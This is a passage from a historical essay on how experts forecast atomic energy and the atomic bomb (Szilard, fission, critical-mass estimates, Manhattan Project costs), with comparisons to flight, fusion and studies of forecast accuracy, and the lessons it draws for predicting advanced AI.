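Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Germany soon after Hitler came to power, was living in London when Rutherford spoke, and the remark bothered him. He later recalled walking the streets that autumn and realising that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. The American Nuclear Society dates this moment to 12 September, the day The Times reported the speech, but the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the timing is disputed. Szilard's memory was fallible. His draft gives 1933 as the publication date of Wells's novel, but that was the year in which Wells had set the breakthrough.

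Szilard had thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing neutrons that split more nuclei. Suppose each reaction sets off k others on average. If k is 0.9, one starting reaction leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 reactions before the process dies out. If k is 2, the number of reactions doubles at every step. After eighty doublings, the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

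A chain reaction avoids the waste Rutherford had described. The experimenter supplies only the first few neutrons and the reaction produces the rest, so it hardly matters how many of those first neutrons miss. The experimenter would therefore not need the better aim that Lawrence had hoped to achieve.

The scheme that Szilard took to Rutherford, however, used alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, rather than neutrons. He proposed to fire them at light elements to knock out protons, which would then split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely either step succeeded, and he dismissed the idea. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told his friend Edward Teller. Badash and colleagues think this rejection may have turned Szilard towards neutrons, which would put his best idea somewhat later than in the popular story.

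### The patent

Szilard began applying for patents in March 1934, completed the specification for a chain reaction in April 1935 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In his analysis on Restricted Data, Wellerstein found that the patent did not describe a bomb, and barely described a reactor. Szilard's main example alternates between two reactions:

- ¹²C + ²n → ¹³C + ¹n
- ⁹Be + ¹n → ⁸Be + ²n

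Carbon absorbs a dineutron (²n), a bound pair of neutrons, and releases a single neutron. Beryllium absorbs that neutron and releases a dineutron, which goes on to another carbon nucleus.

Nobody had detected a dineutron (a bound pair of neutrons), and dineutrons turned out to be unstable. Even if they had been stable, each reaction would have set off only one more. Losses would probably have brought the average below one, and the chain would have died out. Each pair of reactions would have released about 3.3 million electronvolts, compared with about 200 million from a single fission.

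Szilard also suggested a chain reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two. Wellerstein calculated that each such reaction consumes 1.67 million electronvolts rather than releasing energy. In the final version, Szilard also relied on a supposed particle made of four neutrons. He described how a heat exchanger and turbine would draw power from his reactor, but did not know what fuel would make it run.

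Szilard came closer in an earlier application, from March 1934, which described chains of single neutrons and named uranium and thorium as elements that could release energy by breaking up. He was right about uranium, but he cited its emission of alpha particles, which does not show that a neutron will split it. The published patent does not include the passage.

In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked why other physicists had not shared Szilard's interest. Wellerstein replied that they were neither fools nor unimaginative. Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear process nobody had observed, and no experiment supported his guesses about it. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

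Fermi's group had already produced fission in Rome in 1934, when they bombarded uranium and split some of its nuclei. They thought they were making heavier elements, and so did nearly everyone else until the end of 1938. Experimenters produced fission for four years without recognising it, so we can hardly blame other physicists for not expecting it.

### Objections to Wellerstein's verdict

A commenter called Gene, who had once tried to find the British government's file on the patent, thought Wellerstein too hard on Szilard. He made four main points:

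- Rutherford himself had proposed dineutrons in 1920, so they were not a crank's idea.
- The masses published at the time implied that the beryllium reaction would release energy. The mistake lay in the measurements and was not Szilard's.
- Szilard wrote that above a critical thickness "I can produce an explosion", which describes a bomb.
- Physicists had not read the applications. They rejected Szilard's ideas because they believed atomic energy was impossible, and Henry Tizard reportedly asked, "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?"

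Wellerstein answered that Gene was picking the correct parts out of a "swamp of wrongness". He doubted that Szilard had strong reasons to expect an explosion, because Szilard did not know whether his reactions would be fast enough.

That reply is fair about the bomb, but not about everything. If Gene is right about the published masses, a physicist who checked the beryllium reaction in 1934 would have found nothing wrong with its energy balance. And if Szilard's colleagues had not read his patent applications, they cannot have ignored him because of the flaws in them. Wellerstein shows that a careful reader could reasonably have rejected the patent, but not that the people who rejected the idea had good reasons. Rutherford did have one, because he knew from experiment that the particular scheme Szilard brought him would fail.

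Gene also believes that Szilard would have found the neutrons from fission if he had tested uranium himself, because he was looking for them. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard planned to start with other elements and was not an especially clever experimentalist.

The patent work did leave Szilard prepared. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he had been thinking about neutron chains for five years. He saw at once that physicists needed to find out whether each fission released more than one neutron on average. By contrast, Otto Frisch, who had helped explain fission, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague suggested it.

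Even Szilard had been ready to give up. After ruling out a chain reaction in indium, another of his candidates, he wrote to the Admiralty in the last days of 1938 to withdraw the patent. A month later he cabled them to disregard the letter.

### Right about the methods, wrong about the future

The sceptics' claim about the methods known at the time has held up. Rutherford judged those methods more accurately than the newspapers that promised an end to manual labour. Backreaction compares getting power from proton beams to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Aiming the protons more accurately did not make the method practical, and atomic energy eventually came from uranium and neutrons instead.

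Some sceptics also claimed, on much weaker grounds, that no method would ever work. Rutherford's 1922 argument from the age of the planet shows that natural materials do not readily blow up by themselves, but not what people can do with materials they have purified and arranged. Steam engines had never occurred naturally either, but people built them. Millikan's figures identified where the energy was but did not rule out people releasing it.

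Bohr's mistake is harder to avoid, because he judged by the direction of research. As he learned more about nuclear reactions, he understood more exactly why the known routes failed, but he could not learn from this whether another route existed. Fission was discovered less than three years after he spoke. Asking what the best-informed people knew, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, would not have helped either, because Bohr and Rutherford were among those people and had no sign that the discovery was near.

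The optimists were not much better at forecasting. Badash and colleagues point out that the optimists also based their claims on improving known processes, and that nobody anticipated fission. Soddy and Vernadsky were right about the outcome, but they could not have known that a uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons when it splits. If the average had been below one, uranium could not have sustained a chain reaction, and people might now cite Soddy as an example of hype. Vernadsky was sensible to give a range from the near future to a century, but he had no grounds for calling success inevitable.

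Some sceptics about AI may be in Rutherford's position. If Marcus is right that language models are a detour, advanced AI depends on methods that nobody has found. Newport's premise is that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence, and the same was true of atomic power at the start of 1938. The cases differ, though, because physicists had measured the energy they wanted to release, whereas the human brain does not show how much work it would take to build a general intelligence.

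A sceptic can still help forecasters by saying what is missing. The physicist Rudolf Peierls later recalled that the Russian theorist Lev Landau did this in 1934, when he was asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau said that it seemed to be for reactions started by charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Anyone who remembered this in January 1939 would have known to measure whether fission released neutrons.

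## How did the atomic bomb come to look feasible between 1939 and 1945?

By March 1939, three months after the discovery of fission, physicists knew that uranium provided the kind of reaction Szilard had been looking for since 1933, one that a neutron could start and that released both energy and more neutrons. The feasibility of a bomb remained uncertain for years, and both doubters and enthusiasts made estimates that were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

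### Three months in which the evidence changed

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found a much lighter element among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Slow neutrons could split it, so experimenters no longer had to use energy accelerating particles that mostly missed. When Frisch told Niels Bohr about the discovery on 3 January 1939, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "what fools we have been!"

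Badash and colleagues describe how quickly news of fission spread. Bohr took it to the United States, where it leaked at Princeton on 16 January. Physicists at Columbia University in New York confirmed fission on 25 January, and teams in Washington and Baltimore did so three days later. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about it in a newspaper and told Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the pulses from splitting nuclei on an oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

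The next step was to find out whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Frisch at first assumed that it did not, because uranium deposits in the ground had not exploded. This was much the same as Rutherford's argument from the age of the planet, and it failed for the same reason.

The test was cheap. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled borrowing $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which he put inside a block of beryllium. Radiation from the radium made the beryllium give off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons from a piece of uranium placed nearby had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the fast neutrons after an afternoon's work at Columbia. Enrico Fermi, who had moved there from Rome, found them with a different experiment. In March and April, a group in New York estimated an average of 2 neutrons per fission,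 and a group in Paris estimated 3.5. The correct figure is about 2.5.

In November 1938 a careful forecaster had no particular reason to expect atomic energy within ten years. By the following April she knew of a reaction that could sustain itself, provided that not too many neutrons escaped or were wasted. Older methods, such as proton beams, had not improved, so anyone tracking only their efficiency would have missed the change.

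### Fermi's 10 per cent

Before anyone had detected neutrons from fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep the subject secret from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to put this to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!", so Rabi and Szilard went to ask him what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

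The story comes from Szilard, who argued one side and recorded his account on tape in about 1960, more than twenty years later. The exact words of the conversation are less certain than its date, which Badash and colleagues put at around 1 February 1939. That date fits a letter about secrecy that Szilard sent to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on AI risk, ends its account of the exchange with "Fermi reconsidered." In Szilard's account, Fermi did not reconsider, and the conversation began a lasting disagreement. In March, after both groups had seen the neutrons, Fermi agreed to delay publication only because Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. When Joliot-Curie's team published its own results, Fermi insisted on publishing too.

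Fermi took the chain reaction seriously. He had thought of it independently and set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. But he rejected secrecy, which he thought would seriously harm science. Rabi's reply shows why the figure of 10 per cent could not settle that dispute, since the value of a precaution also depends on how bad the danger is. It depends on the precaution's drawbacks too, which Rabi's reply left out. At those odds, a $2,000 experiment was obviously worth doing, but it was harder to decide whether physicists should stop publishing.

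Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI safety, including at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. AI researchers there thought the conservative assumption was that progress would be no faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it was that progress would be faster.

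### A job for the next generation

The possibility of a bomb was public knowledge in 1939, and newspapers covered the subject eagerly. An American science magazine linked fission to explosives on 11 February. At the end of April, Bohr told the American Physical Society that a chain reaction in the right kind of uranium could destroy a laboratory and everything for miles around.

Badash and colleagues conclude that most nuclear physicists considered an atomic bomb too distant for its implications to need careful thought, and supposed that if anyone built one, "the next generation would do it". Nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work. Separating enough of the right uranium isotope looked close to hopeless, and the parts of a bomb would have to come together extremely fast. Many physicists also expected the coming war to end before anyone could solve these problems. The evidence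 is mainly American, and some of it is recollections from decades later, which the historians treat with caution.

These were sensible reasons to think a bomb would be difficult, but they didn't justify expecting it to take a generation. The first bombs fell six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Fermi spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays, and according to Szilard, nobody in the United States experimented on chain reactions in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

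In London, George Thomson also thought a bomb improbable, and considerably less likely than a source of power. But after reading a paper by Joliot-Curie's team on 22 April, he decided that even a slim chance of an explosive had to be investigated. Four days later, a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could.

### From tons to kilograms

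Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. In February 1939 Bohr suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only the rare uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so separating them takes an enormous amount of work.

A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material, because neutrons escape through the surface of the uranium. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface by four but its volume by eight, so neutrons are less likely to escape from a larger sphere. Below a certain mass, called the critical mass, too many neutrons escape for the chain reaction to continue. A surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back into the uranium reduces the mass required. To estimate the cost of a bomb, physicists had to multiply the critical mass by the cost of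 separating each kilogram, and in 1939 they knew neither figure.

Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published the first estimate of the critical mass in May 1939. He put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a reflector. Ord presents these as figures for uranium-235, but he also credits Frisch and Rudolf Peierls as the first to consider fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. Perrin must therefore have assumed something else, probably natural uranium.

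In June 1939 Peierls, then at the University of Birmingham, wrote a paper on critical mass. He hesitated to publish it, but went ahead because he had become convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate a useful quantity of uranium-235. In February 1940 he and Frisch, by then also in Birmingham, asked what would happen if somebody did. They found that the critical mass of uranium-235 was "something like a pound or two".

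Frisch and Peierls changed the assumption about neutron speed as well as the one about material. A bomb needed fast neutrons, which could split enough of the uranium before it blew apart. In a slow reaction, the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. Slow neutrons had seemed the natural choice because they split uranium-235 more readily. Szilard had written about a fast-neutron bomb in March 1939, though he expected it to be too heavy for an aircraft, and Bohr had already picked out uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls combined the two ideas. The American programme went on assuming slow neutrons until the British explained the problem in 1941.

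The British government responded to Frisch and Peierls's memorandum by setting up the MAUD committee. In July 1941 the committee kept both of their assumptions, revised the numbers and arrived at 10 kilograms.

| Date | Mass | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939, Perrin | 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector | Probably natural uranium |
| February 1940, Frisch and Peierls | A pound or two | Nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons |
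| July 1941, MAUD committee | 10 kilograms | The same, with revised numbers |
| August 1945, Hiroshima bomb | 64 kilograms used | Uranium enriched to 80 per cent uranium-235, with a reflector |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the 64 kilograms of uranium was enriched to 80 per cent and so contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235. Ord reports that this was more than double the critical mass for the design, so the true minimum was at most about 25 kilograms. Perrin's lower figure was at least 500 times too high as a guide to what a bomb would need, and "a pound or two" may have been about 50 times too low. Frisch and Peierls proposed a bomb of 5 kilograms, which allowed a margin but was still too small.

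Their error mattered less than Perrin's, because an aircraft could still carry the larger bomb and a rich country could make the material for it. By the end of the war, American plants were producing enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months. If a bomb had needed 13 tons, they would have taken about 40 years to produce enough for one.

### The size of the factory

Bohr said in 1939 that nobody could make a bomb "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". When he saw the scale of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, he joked that he had been right. He was right that separating uranium isotopes was the obstacle, since the complex that did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 60 per cent of the cost. But he had greatly overestimated how much of the economy the project would take up. In 1944, its most expensive year, it took about 0.4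 per cent of American GDP, and at its peak it employed some 125,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of the workforce. It had cost $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, roughly what the country spent on the war in nine days.

The optimists, by contrast, underestimated the cost. The MAUD committee expected a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year to cost $20 million. The American plants for the uranium bomb cost at least $870 million, over 40 times as much, partly because they produced more uranium-235 than the committee had planned for. Using Ord's figures for American production, six bombs a year with about 51 kilograms of uranium-235 in each, the cost for a given output was still about 14 times the estimate. The committee also put the operating cost at $1.4 million a bomb, while Ord calculates that the Americans spent about $97 million. The Americans spent some of that money to save time,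 by developing several methods of separation at once in case one failed.

Underestimating the cost may have helped to get the bomb built. If the committee had known the true cost, it might have advised against the attempt. Badash and colleagues make a similar point about Franklin Roosevelt, who encouraged the project before anyone could have predicted that it would cost two billion dollars.

The estimates of 1939 also left out plutonium, which nobody had yet isolated. Reactors make it from the common isotope uranium-238, and chemists can separate it more easily than they can separate isotopes from each other. This route cost the Americans about a third as much as the uranium bomb, and it supplied the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. But it had a serious difficulty, because plutonium tends to react too early unless explosives crush it together extremely quickly. Ord suspects that the Americans might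 have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen this at the start. Someone who in 1939 had correctly calculated the cost of separating uranium-235 would still have missed a cheaper way to build a bomb.

### What Szilard's campaign achieved

People worried about AI often cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI risk, asked the researcher Katja Grace to check the story. MIRI's *New report* summarises her 2015 conclusions and notes that they were not separately vetted. Grace found that Szilard foresaw that a chain reaction could work, that bombs based on it would have thousands of times the force of any then in use, and that they might matter in the war with Germany, but that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

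Szilard's campaign for secrecy was more successful. He got many sensitive results withheld, until Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate and published the number of neutrons released in fission. Within days German scientists wrote to their government, and several other countries began their own programmes. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project on balance, but that this may have made little difference because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

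Graphite is probably the best example. A reactor needs a material to slow its neutrons, and pure graphite does this well. German physicists measured it wrongly and ruled it out, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In 1940 Szilard pressed Fermi not to publish his accurate measurement. Ord thinks this probably kept the Germans dependent on heavy water. He also notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate value in a prominent journal, which the Germans apparently never noticed.

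Szilard is best known for drafting the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Grace found that the letter led to the Advisory Committee on Uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. This casts doubt on the usual account, repeated in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, that the letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project".

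At the first meeting of the US government's uranium committee, in October 1939, the Army's representative said that morale wins wars and that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself. He still agreed to fund some graphite, and the promised $6,000 arrived the following spring. When the British sent over the MAUD report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and he and Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case for a bomb in Washington. The American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than 100 times as much in the next three.

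Ord still credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the American government involved at all. This is compatible with Grace's finding because the government's first involvement was so small. Szilard's warning, two years before the MAUD report, led only to a committee and the purchase of some graphite. The report gave officials a specific quantity of uranium, a design and a cost estimate, though the Americans did not read it until a visitor pressed them to.

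### Racing a rival that had fallen behind

Early concern may also have done harm. Many scientists joined the British and American programmes because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The German army had an office for nuclear research before the war began, but Germany gave up any serious attempt at a bomb in 1942, and its physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. After the war Einstein said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. On this view, fear of a German bomb led the Allies to build their own, which the Soviet Union then copied with the help of spies.

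Ord defends the decision to race, since nobody in 1940 could have counted on Germany failing. Germany had a head start in political support, and it had enough industry, as it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Its main weakness was a shortage of exceptional physicists, because the Nazis had driven many of them abroad.

This is a good defence of starting the project, but a weaker defence of how the Allies ran it afterwards. Ord is surprised that they did very little spying on the German programme until late in the war. In 1943, still without reliable information, leading American scientists feared that the Germans had been running a reactor for years and might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material. They began theoretical work on doing the same, and dropped it when further analysis suggested that such an attack by Germany was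 unlikely.

Before 1942, better intelligence would have revealed a German programme worth worrying about, so it would not have slowed the race. After that, it might have persuaded some scientists to stop, though their governments were still at war. The Allies were not complacent about preparing, but they did not watch Germany nearly closely enough to know when the danger had receded.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

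The atomic bomb is a counterexample to the claim that a technology that is weak now must be far from becoming powerful. Atomic energy went from useless in 1938 to decisive in 1945. But one famous case cannot show how often such changes happen. The history also partly supports sceptics about AI, because the optimists of the 1930s relied on methods that never worked.

When experts say that a technology would take too much money or too many people, their estimate may depend on one assumption that nobody has examined. For the bomb, assuming a different material and neutron speed cut the estimated mass from tons to kilograms. Estimates for advanced AI could rest on similar assumptions, so it could prove easier to build than sceptics think, or much more expensive than its promoters think, just as the bomb cost far more than the MAUD committee had budgeted.

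Despite wartime security, the Manhattan Project's key ideas reached the Soviet Union within roughly two months to two years. Ord concludes that a leading AI developer could not count on a lead long enough to leave safety work until the end, and should do it alongside the rest. Many Western sympathisers helped the Soviet spies, as Ord acknowledges, so another rival might learn less. He also warns that AI's circumstances differ from the bomb's. When he wrote, he saw no world war approaching, and he expected companies to play a much larger part.

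The two cases differ more deeply in what the scientists knew. Einstein's equation told physicists how much energy was available decades before they could release it. After the discovery of fission, they could also calculate how much uranium a bomb would need, though their early calculations were poor. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they cannot calculate which abilities a system must have to match people at most intellectual work, or how much computing power would produce them. They also don't agree on what would count as reaching that point.

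A lump of uranium below the critical mass does not explode, so physicists had no series of small bombs from which to measure a trend. AI systems do useful work and cause some harm long before they match people. AI forecasters therefore have far more intermediate evidence than Bohr had in 1936, although they must argue about what it means. Oppenheimer gave up his proof within hours because everyone in the room agreed on what the oscilloscope pulses showed. Nobody has proposed an AI experiment that would settle the matter so quickly for both sides.

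## What do other technologies show about sceptical forecasts?

Writers who warn against complacency about AI often cite the atomic bomb because the sceptics were wrong about it. A case chosen for that reason cannot show how often sceptics are wrong. Suppose experts dismiss a hundred proposed technologies and five of them are built anyway. Historians write books about those five, and hardly anyone remembers the other ninety-five. A reader who knows only the books will think sceptics are nearly always wrong, although in this example they were right 95 per cent of the time.

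To avoid this mistake, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often something happened across all comparable cases, not just the surprising ones. But it is hard to say which cases are comparable. Advanced AI could count as a technology that eminent scientists have dismissed, as one that companies are spending heavily to build, or as an attempt to copy something living things already do. These classes probably have different base rates, and nobody has a complete list of any of them. Someone who picks examples freely can make advanced AI look close by choosing aeroplanes, or remote by choosing fusion power.

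### Powered flight

In a speech in France in 1908, when he was already famous, Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. A biography that his brother Orville authorised gives the figure as a thousand years. The number is therefore doubtful, but Wilbur had reason to be discouraged. The glider the brothers tested in the summer of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes. Their next glider flew well, and in December 1903 they flew with an engine.

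The astronomer Simon Newcomb gave more general reasons for doubt in magazine articles in 1901 and 1903. He argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies the area of its wings by four but its weight by eight, so a machine big enough to carry a passenger would be too heavy to fly. He also thought a pilot could not land safely, because an aeroplane falls when it slows down.

Newcomb's geometry was right, but lift also rises with the square of speed. A machine with four times the wing area and eight times the weight can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if its engine is powerful enough. Newcomb claimed only that nobody could build a practical flying machine from known materials, machinery and forces. The Wrights did it with wood, cloth and a petrol engine, so Newcomb, unlike Rutherford, was wrong even about the methods of his day.

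### Doubts that held up for decades

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. He had good grounds for optimism, since fusion powers the sun and the United States had set it off in a bomb in 1952. But a power station has to keep its fuel at over a hundred million degrees for long enough to release more energy than the heating uses. Physicists track progress by multiplying the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Between the late 1960s and the 1990s they raised this figure more than a thousandfold, but it was still too low for a power station.

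Lawrence Lidsky, a fusion engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 1983 that even a working fusion reactor might not be worth buying. He said fast neutrons would damage its structure, and it would be larger and more complicated than an ordinary nuclear reactor of the same power. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

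Nuclear-powered aircraft failed for a simpler reason, the weight of the radiation shield. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on them before President Kennedy cancelled the work in 1961. A converted bomber carried a working reactor on test flights, but the reactor did not drive the engines. Ford showed a model of an atomic car, the Nucleon, in 1958 and never built it. Both the aircraft and the car needed a light shield. About a centimetre of lead halves the intensity of typical gamma rays, so reducing them to a millionth takes about twenty halvings, or some 20 centimetres. Designers could improve the reactor without changing that figure much. A submarine can carry the weight, and the first nuclear submarine put to sea in 1955.

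In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules exactly in place. He warned that they might multiply out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the machines' fingers would be too thick to work among atoms and would stick to whatever they moved. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins without such fingers. This is a good answer to the claim that no molecular machine can work, but it does not show how to build one as versatile as Drexler's, and nobody has built one in the forty years since his book.

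In two of these cases, people knew from the start that the goal was physically possible, because stars fuse hydrogen and bacteria copy themselves. The same is true of general intelligence, because the human brain has it.

Newcomb and the critics of nuclear aircraft both pointed to a specific obstacle involving weight. Aircraft designers could get round Newcomb's by flying faster, but nothing much lighter than lead could serve as a shield. When a sceptic names an obstacle, it is worth asking what else engineers could change to compensate.

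### How often progress jumps

The atomic bomb suggests that a technology can jump far ahead of its earlier trend. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, examined 38 trends to see how often this happens. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a large jump as one worth at least a hundred years, and a robust jump as one that clearly departs from the earlier trend.

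Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that ten events had produced jumps that were both large and robust. The results can look very different depending on how one states them:

- Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump.
- The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, which is a chance of about 1 per cent in any ten years.
- They accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend.

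Someone could use the same data to argue that jumps are common, by quoting the 32 per cent, or rare, by quoting the 1 per cent. The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so AI Impacts (2015) treats the results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But most of the jumps came after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years, so the yearly average may be too low for modern times.

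Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, but in none of the six trends in how well products did their main job. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and errors in labelling images, had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

The history of explosives shows that a sceptical forecast can be right on one measure and wrong on another. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. But according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025), early nuclear weapons gave no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. A 1938 forecast of little improvement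 over the next ten years would therefore have been about right for power per dollar but very wrong for power by weight.

Sceptical forecasts based on accepted theory have sometimes been wrong too. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists took a theory published in 1957 to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related ceramic did so above 90 kelvin.

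A large jump can also be useless. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace counts this as about 400 years of progress in size. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures, forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

Some jumps result from steady progress that people were not measuring. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when an aeroplane first crossed without stopping, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Someone who followed only the record would have seen no sign of this progress for sixteen years, but could have seen the change coming by also following the range of aircraft. Grace makes the same point about the first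 intercontinental missiles.

Steady progress can also prove sceptics wrong. Airspeed records showed no sudden jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956, but by then the early doubts about flight were long out of date. So the rarity of sudden jumps is no reason to be confident that a technology will stay weak.

### Checking forecasts against dates

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked whether events predicted in old forecasts had happened on time, and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only two made a significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical methods were more accurate than the rest, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting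 when. The forecasters dated events too late about as often as too early.

That study covered about 300 forecasts. The same company later checked 1,055, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that numerical and short-range forecasts again did best.

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 of them, on subjects from population to space travel. She usually counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30 per cent of the predicted wait. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 47 of the 128 technology forecasts (37 per cent) succeeded. Forecasts made more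 than twenty years ahead did no worse than those made ten years ahead.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Documents they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The poor result for experts is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because nearly all of their forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964. Among the numerical forecasts, 68 per cent of those in one NASA document succeeded, but only 20 per cent of those in a United Nations report on agriculture did. A forecast's subject and authors may have affected its success as much as the method did.

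Mullins also found no overall tendency to predict events too early or too late. But she measured error from the date an event happened, which excludes premature predictions of events that still haven't happened. If these were included, the errors would probably lean towards optimism.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) reported in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half were good forecasts that came true in time. But about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, and could not explain why. This difference matters to any argument that cites fusion or nuclear cars against AI, though predicting faster computers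 is not the same as predicting general intelligence.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, came to doubt that he could learn much from such collections of old forecasts. He explains in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that old forecasts are often vague and seldom include a probability. Researchers also usually cannot tell how hard the forecasts were to make, so a high score may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. He was also unconvinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins compared the forecasts with.

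These collections are also poorly suited to judging sceptics, because they consist mainly of predictions that something would happen and so measure the mistakes of people who expected change. A fair test of scepticism would need a similar collection of claims that something would not happen by a certain date, including all the unremarkable ones that came true.

### Two verdicts on futurists

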